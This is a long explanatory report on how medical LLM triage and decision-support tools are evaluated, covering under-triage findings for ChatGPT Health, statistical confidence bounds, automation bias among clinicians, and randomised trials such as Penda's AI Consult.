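OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports on the first independent safety evaluation of it, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the medical school published in *Nature Medicine* in February. They presented 60 written cases from 21 fields of medicine under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 answers, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Three physicians independently rated each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency.

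ChatGPT Health under-escalated 52% of the emergencies and over-escalated 64.8% of the non-urgent cases. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes the over-escalated cases as people wrongly told to seek immediate care. But Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the chatbot sent none of them to an emergency room and suggested steps such as a doctor's appointment. Healthcare Brew's account is more plausible, because on a four-level scale, advice one level too high already counts as over-escalation.

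ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it was more likely to advise less urgent care when the message played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7), according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a ratio of 11.7 would raise a 5% chance of less urgent advice to about 38%. Patients often play down their symptoms, so the clinic assistant's test set should include messages in which they do.

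OpenAI objected to the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single verdict on one message.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the study's released data and found a more basic weakness: only four of the 60 cases had an unambiguous emergency label. Two were of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Each of the four was tested under 16 conditions, which gave 64 answers. Of these, 33 were wrong, which is the reported 52%, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma.

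They then gave the original form of the four cases to six other models and varied how the models received and answered them:

| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| The study's original prompt | A letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| The same facts in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| The same facts in a patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

LLM judges converted the free-text answers into levels and placed all the "missed" emergencies one level too low, at "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Many of those answers advised the patient to be seen the same day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and a one-letter score omits that condition.

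This is strong evidence that 52% is not a general rate for missed emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product, and the physician who reviewed a sample of the answers was a co-author. The models also gave new answers in each format, so some of the difference may come from the advice rather than the scoring. An earlier version of the paper suggested that natural conversation restored the models' performance, but the larger experiment did not support this.

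The clinic assistant always picks one of three levels, so its makers should test it in that format. Before the test, they also need to write a rule for scoring a reply that recommends an appointment but adds "go to urgent care now if the weakness spreads". Counting that reply as fully correct would be too generous if the patient's arm is already weak.

An average can hide errors because those in opposite directions cancel out. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbers levels of urgency from 1 to 4 and subtracts the right level from the advised one, so a negative result means under-escalation. One patient sent home with an emergency (−3) and three patients advised one level too high (+1 each) average out to zero. A report therefore has to give the rates of under-escalation and over-escalation separately. The chatbots missed 23 emergencies and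 rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases, so the clinic assistant's makers could not expect to catch such errors by sending only low-confidence answers to a nurse.

### How much a clean test proves

If the clinic assistant makes no severe errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of severe errors could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no severe errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound, the highest rate that is still plausible after the test, which is very close to 3/n. A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 cases without a severe error.

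The clinic receives 100,000 messages a year. If the test cases were a random sample of those, finding no severe errors in 300 cases would be compatible with as many as 1,000 severe errors a year, and finding none in 3,000 cases with as many as 100. A single severe error among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. The company would then need roughly 4,700 cases in total, with no second severe error, to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000.

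Most tests do produce some errors, and then the company needs an interval with two ends. Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the assistant recognises. If it recognises 285 of 300, the measured sensitivity is 95%. One good choice for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where s is the measured share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. Here it runs from about 92% to 97%. With 2,000 urgent messages a year, the assistant might miss anywhere from about 60 to 160 of them. It would fail the earlier criterion for under-escalation, which required the upper end of the interval to lie below 5%, because the upper end is about 8%.

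All of these calculations assume that the results are independent. The 64 answers behind the ChatGPT Health figure are not, since they concern only four cases, and a model that misjudges one version of a case will often misjudge the others. If each case has m versions and the correlation between results for versions of the same case is ρ, then N results contain about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. A company that ran 100 cases 30 times each therefore could not claim to have tested 3,000 cases. Wu and colleagues report correlations between 0.5 and 0.85 within NOHARM's cases, each of which has 11 versions, so its 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. They allow for this by calculating their intervals from repeated random draws of whole cases, with all their versions.

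### Repeated runs and the worst case

Repeated runs distinguish two kinds of failure that look the same in a single run. Suppose one version of the assistant always fails on the same 5% of urgent messages, while another has a 5% chance of failing on any urgent message each time it runs. Both average a 5% error rate. Over ten runs, the first version still fails on only 5% of messages, but the second fails at least once on about 40% of them (1 − 0.95^10).

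Worst-case reporting counts a message as failed if any run went wrong. The result can only get worse as the number of runs grows, so it means little unless the company also reports that number. A patient normally receives one answer, so the average is the right figure for estimating harm, but the worst case is better for finding messages that the assistant cannot handle reliably. The same method works with reworded messages, and Wu and colleagues report how each model's worst score falls as they add more versions of a case.

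The two versions also need different remedies. The makers could run the erratic version three times on every message and use the most urgent answer. It would then under-escalate only if all three runs failed, which would happen about once in 8,000 urgent messages if the runs are independent. However, it would also over-escalate more often. Repetition would not help the consistent version. Its makers would have to read the failed messages and change the training data, the instructions or the filters.

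### Rare dangers and patient groups

A test set with a higher share of urgent messages than real use measures under-escalation well but distorts the overall error rate. To correct this, the company multiplies the error rate for each type of message by that type's share in real use and adds up the results. Suppose the set contains 1,000 urgent and 1,000 non-urgent messages, and the assistant makes severe errors on 50 of the urgent messages and 1 of the non-urgent ones, perhaps by suggesting a dangerous dose. The raw error rate is 2.55%. If only 2% of real messages are urgent, the estimated rate in the clinic is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%.

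That comes to about 200 severe errors a year, half of them on non-urgent messages. The non-urgent half is very uncertain because it rests on a single error in 1,000 messages. The upper bound on that rate is 0.47%, or about 460 severe errors a year among the clinic's 98,000 non-urgent messages. The company chose many urgent messages to measure the obvious danger, but it may still need several thousand non-urgent ones. Nobody knows what share of real messages would resemble the dangerous ones that clinicians invented, so the company should report those results separately and leave them out of the estimate.

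The same difficulty arises when comparing groups of patients. Suppose 30 of the 300 urgent messages came from patients who write limited English, and the assistant recognised 27 of them (90%), compared with 258 of the other 270 (96%). The interval for 27 out of 30 runs from about 74% to 97%, so the test cannot show whether these patients are worse off. If the test had included 300 urgent messages from this group and the assistant had recognised 270, the interval would run from 86% to 93%, enough to conclude that it misses this group's urgent messages more often. The company should therefore collect extra urgent messages from groups it has reason to worry about. It should also name the groups before the test, because if it checks 20 groups with no real differences, on average one will still look significantly different at the usual 5% threshold.

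Matched messages can detect smaller differences. The company takes one message, changes only what identifies the patient's group, and compares the advice, running each version several times to separate the effect from chance. According to epocrates, the ChatGPT Health study varied race, gender and barriers to care in this way and found no significant effect from any of them. But the study included only four clear emergencies, so it could easily have missed a difference that matters for emergency patients. Matched messages also don't reflect how people from different groups actually write, so the company needs real messages from each group as well.

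## Testing the model with the people who will use it

A benchmark tests only the model's answer, but in the clinic the patient also has to describe the problem, understand the reply and act on it. Suppose 80% of patients with an urgent problem mention the fact that makes it urgent, the assistant gives 95% of those patients the right advice, and 90% of the patients who get that advice follow it. If the assistant never gives the right advice without that fact, and leaving the nurse aside, only about 68% get urgent care. The company therefore usually has to test the person and the model together.

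### Patients with chatbots

In a poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of US adults who had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well this works in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They drew up ten medical scenarios with a group of doctors, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). About 1,300 people in the UK had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, such as calling their GP or going to an urgent clinic. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group could use anything else, such as an internet search.

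*Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that chatbots given the full text of each scenario identified the condition in 94.9% of cases. By comparison, people using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They chose the right action in less than 44%, and they did no better than the control group on either measure, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

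Participants and chatbots both contributed to the poor communication. Participants often left out relevant facts, and some misunderstood the chatbot's options or ignored its advice, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. The chatbots sometimes offered several diagnoses and courses of action. In one pair of conversations, one user was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

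The participants were reading about an illness rather than experiencing it. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. A written scenario also gives participants wording they can copy, so the makers of the clinic assistant could instead film actors describing the symptoms and ask participants to write to the clinic in their own words.

Some later work covers newer models, but much of it has no human users. Fraile Navarro and colleagues and *CARE-Bench*, for example, both used written cases. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) did involve users, with 802 US adults and 866 conversations in the Google Health app. Some participants used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Others used an agent built on the same LLM that followed a fixed workflow, first collecting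 the person's clinical background and then listing questions for the doctor. The agent's output fitted the person's health context 98.9% of the time, against 90.4% for the plain chatbot. Medical safety was high in all groups.

This doesn't overturn the Oxford result, because everyone had an AI tool and the task was preparing for a visit, not deciding how urgent a problem was. But it suggests that software can get better results from the same model by asking for missing facts.

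### Doctors who leave out good advice

Wu and colleagues, who built the NOHARM benchmark, also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions: internet search and reference works without AI, GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and any resource they liked, including AI. The order varied between physicians so that practice or tiredness would not favour one condition. The researchers then scored all 606 plans with the rubrics and automated grader they had used for the models.

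The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Wu and colleagues call the gain modest, and assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. Only 72 physicians sent GPT-5.4 any messages, and they averaged 1.8 per case. The transcripts show that physicians often left the model's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's own.

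Physicians who used AI did much better than those who did not, but they chose to use it, so they may have differed in skill or had easier cases. As with the models, the strict grading may have penalised physicians for not writing down obvious follow-up.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other trials with similar results. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In 2025, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Doctors working with the model did not reliably beat the model alone in either of the later trials. The makers of the clinic assistant therefore can't assume that a nurse with a model will do at least as well as the better of the two would alone.

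### Doctors who accept wrong advice

The physicians in NOHARM relied on the model too little. The nurse in the clinic has to reject the model's bad advice, so relying on the model too much is the greater danger there.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

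The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the three unaltered cases, scores on the altered ones fell by about 28 points. Automation bias may not explain all of that loss, because correct advice may have helped the comparison group on the same cases where wrong advice misled the others. A third group without AI would have shown how many physicians could solve those cases unaided.

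A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average rating from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark accuracy from that of the case ratings. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error, which is probably easier when a researcher planted it than when LLMs tend to share it.

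A convincing justification may make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

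In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model wrong. Physicians who thought no source supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a physician already inclined to switch may have judged the sources more generously. Still, the company should test nurses with and without the written reason that the clinic assistant puts beside each recommendation, because the reason could help them spot some errors and make others harder to spot.

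### Clinicians who mislead the model

A clinician's mistake can also change the model's answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models, many differing only in how much the model reasoned before answering. They ran each of 61 published hospital cases 20 times in each condition: alone, with an expert's notes, and with misleading notes. The misleading notes left out the right diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, most of them potentially harmful. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

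The right diagnosis appeared in the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often when the model had the expert's notes, but those notes already contained the diagnosis. With misleading notes, the right diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

The models also repeated many of the harmful steps. Lopez and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a filter that kept only steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs. For the second, which they tested on three models, they told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, added a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure, or did both. The table gives the average share of harmful steps that the models repeated.

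| Potential harm | All configurations, in any of 20 runs | All configurations, in more than half of the runs | Three models, original wording, any run | Three models, changed wording, any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 53.1% | 20.7% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 19.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 31.1% | 23.5% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 29.6% | 23.5% |

The filter appears to remove more than 80% of the potentially fatal steps, but the unfiltered figure is a worst-case count over 20 runs, so the benefit to a clinician who asks once is smaller. The filter also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps from the expert's notes. Changing the wording helped least with the most dangerous steps, and one rewording increased the share of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 repeated, from 40.7% to 51.9%.

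Arguing with the model is also an unreliable check. When the simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one in 97% of runs. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on did so in no more than 7.3%, but when its initial diagnosis was wrong, it accepted a correct argument only about a quarter of the time.

This is less of a risk for the clinic assistant because it answers before the nurse has written anything. If the company later lets nurses add a note, such as "probably a trapped nerve", the company should test the assistant with mistaken notes. Otherwise a nurse may take the model's agreement for a second opinion when the model is only repeating the note.

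### A human-factors validation study

Device makers already test people and products together in human-factors studies like UpDoc's. The FDA expects this work to consider the users, the places where they use the device, and its interface. For the clinic assistant, the final study could go as follows:

1. List the critical tasks, in which a mistake or an omission could cause serious harm. The nurse has to read the whole message, compare it with the advice and raise the level if it is too low. The patient has to say when a symptom began and understand that "urgent care" means now.
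2. Recruit people like the real users, with nurses and patients as separate groups. Company staff will not do. *CARE-Bench* cites a US survey in which 36% of adults had basic or lower health literacy and only 12% were proficient, so the patient group has to include people who find medical text difficult.
3. Use the finished product. Give the training that a clinic would give, and let some days pass before the test, so that people forget as much of it as they normally would.
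4. Recreate the clinic, with a queue of messages, a ringing phone and the usual screen. The staff who run the test must not help or hint.
5. Record every use error, near miss and hesitation, and interview the participants afterwards. A nurse who approved wrong advice may have overlooked the word "numb", trusted the model or clicked the wrong button.
6. Trace each error to its cause, change the product and test again. If the nurse missed a symptom because the screen shows only the first three lines of a message, more training is a poor remedy.

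Such studies often use about 15 people from each user group, which is enough to find common problems. A problem that affects a fifth of nurses, for example, has about a 96% chance of showing up at least once among 15 of them. But 15 nurses are far too few to measure how often nurses catch errors.

### Estimating the nurse's catch rate

The hazard table includes the assumption that the nurse catches 30% of under-escalated urgent messages. To measure the actual rate, the company needs real errors that the model made in earlier tests, because invented ones may be too obvious. At an error rate of 5%, the company would need about 2,000 urgent test messages to collect 100 errors.

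Suppose 40 nurses each handle 200 messages, 5 of which contain one of these errors, and two nurses see each error. If they raise the level to urgent care in 60 of the 200 instances, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 37%. But one careless nurse may miss all five, so the results are not independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between a nurse's results, the 200 instances provide about as much information as 111 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 22% and 39%. In the hazard table, that range corresponds to roughly 6 to 8 serious harms a year.

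Other nurses should see the same messages without any advice, a comparison the trial in Pakistan did not include. If these nurses recognise 80% of the messages as urgent, against 30% for nurses who see the wrong advice, the advice is misleading the nurses who see it. The company could then hide it until the nurse has chosen a level. If the nurses without advice recognise only 35%, the messages are hard to judge, and a follow-up question to the patient would probably help more.

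The study also has to count the cases where nurses wrongly change the assistant's correct advice, which are missing from the hazard table. The assistant gives the right advice on 1,900 of the 2,000 urgent messages a year. If nurses lower the urgency level on 1% of those, 19 patients lose the urgent care they would have been offered, which cancels most of the benefit from the 30 errors caught.

A test without time pressure may overstate the catch rate, because a nurse with no queue can read each message twice. The evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI that was not an LLM. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that share, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The 560 include assessments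 in which the AI was right, so the 7% is not the share of AI errors that the experts missed.

Frequent planted errors are probably a bigger problem, because nurses who keep finding errors are likely to keep looking for them. In the clinic, this kind of error occurs in about one in 1,000 messages, so a nurse who handles 100 a day would see one about every ten working days. In the study above, one message in 40 contains a planted error, which is 25 times the clinical rate. In the trial in Pakistan, half the cases had flawed advice.

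Testing at the natural rate of one error in 1,000 messages would take 200,000 messages to produce 200 errors. The company can use fewer messages by giving separate groups of nurses one error in every 20, 40 or 200 messages, without telling them how many to expect. If the share of errors the nurses catch falls from 45% to 35% to 25% as errors become rarer, the company should assume that it will be below 25% in the clinic, where errors are rarer still.

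## Running clinical studies

Nurses in a test know that no patient will suffer if they miss something, and volunteers may describe chest pain they don't have. The company therefore needs evidence from real patients, or from something close to them. The FDA's discussion paper calls this step clinical confirmation. According to Innolitics, it lists five methods in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The agency writes that it "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case", but its risk grid does not show when one is needed, so the judgements below are inferences from what each method can detect.

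### The five methods

In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the finished product on data from real patients whose care is already over. For the clinic assistant, the data are past messages, and the clinic's records may also show what happened next. If they show that a patient had a stroke, the company doesn't need a panel to judge whether her message was urgent. The method is quick, puts nobody at risk and can cover thousands of messages. But the assistant cannot ask these patients follow-up questions, such as when the weakness began, and the evaluation cannot show whether patients would misunderstand the assistant's replies. The records also lack outcomes for people who went elsewhere. A retrospective evaluation is probably enough for a function low on the grid, such as advice on a mild rash.

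In a shadow deployment, the product runs in a live workflow without affecting care, as Arnold & Porter explains. The assistant would read each message on arrival and store its advice where neither the nurse nor the patient could see it. The company would then learn how well the assistant handles this month's messages, including about 170 urgent ones, with real network delays. It would not learn whether the advice helps or misleads nurses, because they never see it, and it could not fully test a product that asks follow-up questions, because nobody would answer them. The company also has to decide beforehand what to do if the assistant flags a possible stroke and the nurse has only booked an appointment. Checking such cases the same day protects patients, but the run then affects their care. Shadow deployment could be enough for a new version of a product whose effect on users the company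 has already measured.

Standardised patients are actors trained to present the same case every time. They can answer questions and present rare emergencies without danger to anyone. Google used actors to compare AMIE, its conversational medical system, with 21 primary care doctors at managing disease over time. In the blinded comparison, specialists found that AMIE matched the doctors in overall reasoning and that its plans were more precise and closer to guidelines. However, actors have learned the relevant facts and aren't frightened or in pain. The method could support a claim that a product takes a good history, but it can't show that patients do better with the product, because actors have no illness to recover from.

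Clinicians can also adjudicate real cases, with or without knowing which decisions involved the product. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did this with an early version of its AI tool. Its quality team reviewed 100 random visits, one of which had too little documentation to judge. The team rated 85 of the tool's outputs above neutral, 14 as neutral and none as harmful. With none harmful out of 99, the true rate of harmful outputs could still be about 3%. The reviewers also worked for the organisation that had introduced the tool. Adjudicators see only what the clinician wrote down, which is a further limitation. Adjudication may be enough when earlier research has linked the decision to the patient's health, as it has for rapid stroke treatment.

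A prospective study enrols patients before they receive care and records what happens to them. If patients are randomly assigned to use the product or not, the study can show that the product caused a difference in health, which none of the other methods can. A prospective study is also the slowest and most expensive method. The clinic assistant probably needs a prospective study because it directs action in emergencies and the company claims that care is at least as safe as before.

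### AI Consult: better decisions

AI Consult, the tool at Penda, is probably the best-studied medical LLM in real care. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but may overrule it.

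*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given about half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had access. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

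Korom and colleagues report one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. About half the visits still had a treatment error by this standard, so either the raters were strict or there was a serious problem with care. Physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22).

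The study provides little evidence about the AI's effect on patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved, and the tool had slowed down because so many officers were using it at once. Penda made it faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then dropped to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group,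 where the tool ran without showing its alerts. The 13% reduction therefore reflects the combined effect of the software and these measures, and a clinic that only installs the software should expect a smaller one.

### AI Consult: no clear gain in health

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested an almost identical version of AI Consult in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 patients. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and family physicians judged the reported events.

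Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. Comparing patients within clinics is sensible, but the evidence of benefit is weak because the benefit appears only after adjustment and even then is not statistically significant.

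As in the earlier study, expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The trial found no difference in correct use of antibiotics for fever or incorrect use of malaria drugs, although few patients qualified for either comparison.

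The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the AI Consult trial at Penda as one of the first randomised trials in the world to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. The trial may have missed some benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. Finding it could matter for years, but an infant with an unnoticed defect might still seem well after 14 days. The trial also had no campaign to make officers use the tool, and Penda already audited its care regularly, which left less to improve.

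Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but they warn in their discussion that the trial did not establish equivalent safety for rare, severe harm. The warning is better supported. Independent reviewers linked none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool. These events affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and the interval ranges from 70% lower odds with the tool to almost twice the odds.

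### AMIE with real patients

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) announced Google's first study of AMIE in real care, conducted with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. AMIE took histories by text chat from patients with urgent concerns at an academic primary care clinic and told them what might be wrong. According to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, one safety measure was how often a human supervisor had to interrupt.

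*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that AMIE presented possible diagnoses safely. The overall quality of its diagnoses and management plans was similar to that of the clinic's doctors, even though it could not see the patients' records. These findings are about AMIE's decisions, since a feasibility study does not compare the health of patients with and without the system. The study also tested AMIE together with a supervisor who could stop it. Feasibility studies are usually too small to rule out rare dangers.

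Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes Google's nationwide randomised study with the healthcare provider Included Health as ongoing. Until the results are published, nobody can say whether patients who talk to AMIE end up healthier.

### Therapy chatbots and sham controls

Trials of therapy chatbots measure health more directly, because the chatbot treats the symptoms being measured. The best-known, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), randomised 210 adults to four weeks with the chatbot Therabot or to a waiting list. Participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. On a 27-point questionnaire, depression scores fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group.

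The people on the waiting list improved more than 40% as much as those who received treatment. People often join a trial when they feel worst and then get better anyway. The treated group's remaining 3.5 points of improvement may not all come from the therapy, since Therabot's users knew they were getting something new, had a chatbot to talk to every day, and rated their own symptoms. Staff monitored the conversations and could intervene, so the trial is weak evidence about an unsupervised chatbot.

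In its November 2025 paper for its advisory committee, the FDA raised the problem that many people in mental-health studies respond to a placebo. Trials therefore typically compare the device with a sham or an active control that matches it in everything except the therapeutic element. The sham should take up about as much of users' time as the device, be as easy to use and show similar content. Staff need comparable training for both versions, and someone independent should check the blinding procedures before the main trial starts.

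A sham for Therabot might be an equally friendly chatbot that talks about hobbies. It would be hard to build, because an LLM told not to give therapy may start giving it when a user says she feels hopeless, and the sham must still respond to a risk of suicide. It is also unclear which part of a supportive conversation is the placebo. If feeling listened to is part of how therapy works, a sham that gives users that feeling will also help them, and the trial will understate the real product's benefit.

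A waiting list can still be the right comparison when a patient's alternative is no therapy. The FDA's paper gives the invented example of a patient with depression who has refused therapy but is willing to try a software device. Comparison with a waiting list shows how much better off she might be with the device, whatever the reason. Only a sham-controlled trial shows whether the therapeutic content contributes anything. Data without a control group can't show either. This will be a problem for companies in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which lets them collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. Participants include Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, according to MedTech Dive.

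### Choosing the comparator

For products with open-ended output, the FDA is considering several comparators, which Wilson Sonsini lists. Applied to the clinic assistant, they ask different questions:

| Comparator | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard, such as the final diagnosis | Was the advice right? | Most patients with a cough never get a definite diagnosis |
| Panel of clinicians | Does the advice meet the accepted standard of care? | The panel has more time than a working nurse and may share a mistaken belief |
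| Typical clinician | Is the advice as good as that of the person who would otherwise give it? | Typical advice may be poor, and someone has to decide who is typical |
| Care without the device | Are patients better off with the assistant? | The answer depends on how good the clinic already is |

Whether an assistant appears safe and effective depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a nurse using the assistant under-escalates 4% of urgent messages, and a typical nurse working alone under-escalates 8%. The assistant compares well with the typical nurse, but it fails if the company has promised to stay within 2% of a panel's judgement. Patients could benefit even from mediocre immediate advice if their clinic takes two days to answer messages, but they might be worse off if they would otherwise have phoned a nurse straight away.

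Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is interested in comparing devices with "a median clinician in practice". The agency notes that it would then have to choose between generalists and specialists. It also suggests evaluating the clinician and the device as a team. For the clinic assistant, that means comparing nurses who have it with nurses who don't, in the same clinics over the same months.

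A claim of "at least as safe" also needs a non-inferiority margin, set before the trial. This margin is the largest loss the company would still accept, and the entire confidence interval has to stay within it. In the Penda trial, the interval ran from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The tool would have met a margin of 2 more, but Agweyu and colleagues set no margin in advance, and one chosen after the results are known can't support the claim.

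### How many patients a trial needs

An endpoint is the result a trial uses to judge the product. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between endpoints that are easier to attribute to the LLM and endpoints, such as death, that matter more but depend on many other things. The more serious endpoints are usually also rarer, so trials that measure them need more participants.

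To compare two proportions, p₁ without the product and p₂ with it, each arm of the trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The last three rows of the table concern the clinic assistant and count messages, and all the rates are invented.

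| Endpoint | Without the product | With the product | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors | 20% | 16% | About 1,450 patients |
| The same, in clusters of 100 | 20% | 16% | About 4,300 patients |
| Urgent messages that get too little care | 8% | 4% | About 550 urgent messages |
| All messages needed to find those 550 | | | About 27,500 messages |
| Serious harm | 16 per 100,000 | 8 per 100,000 | About 294,000 messages |

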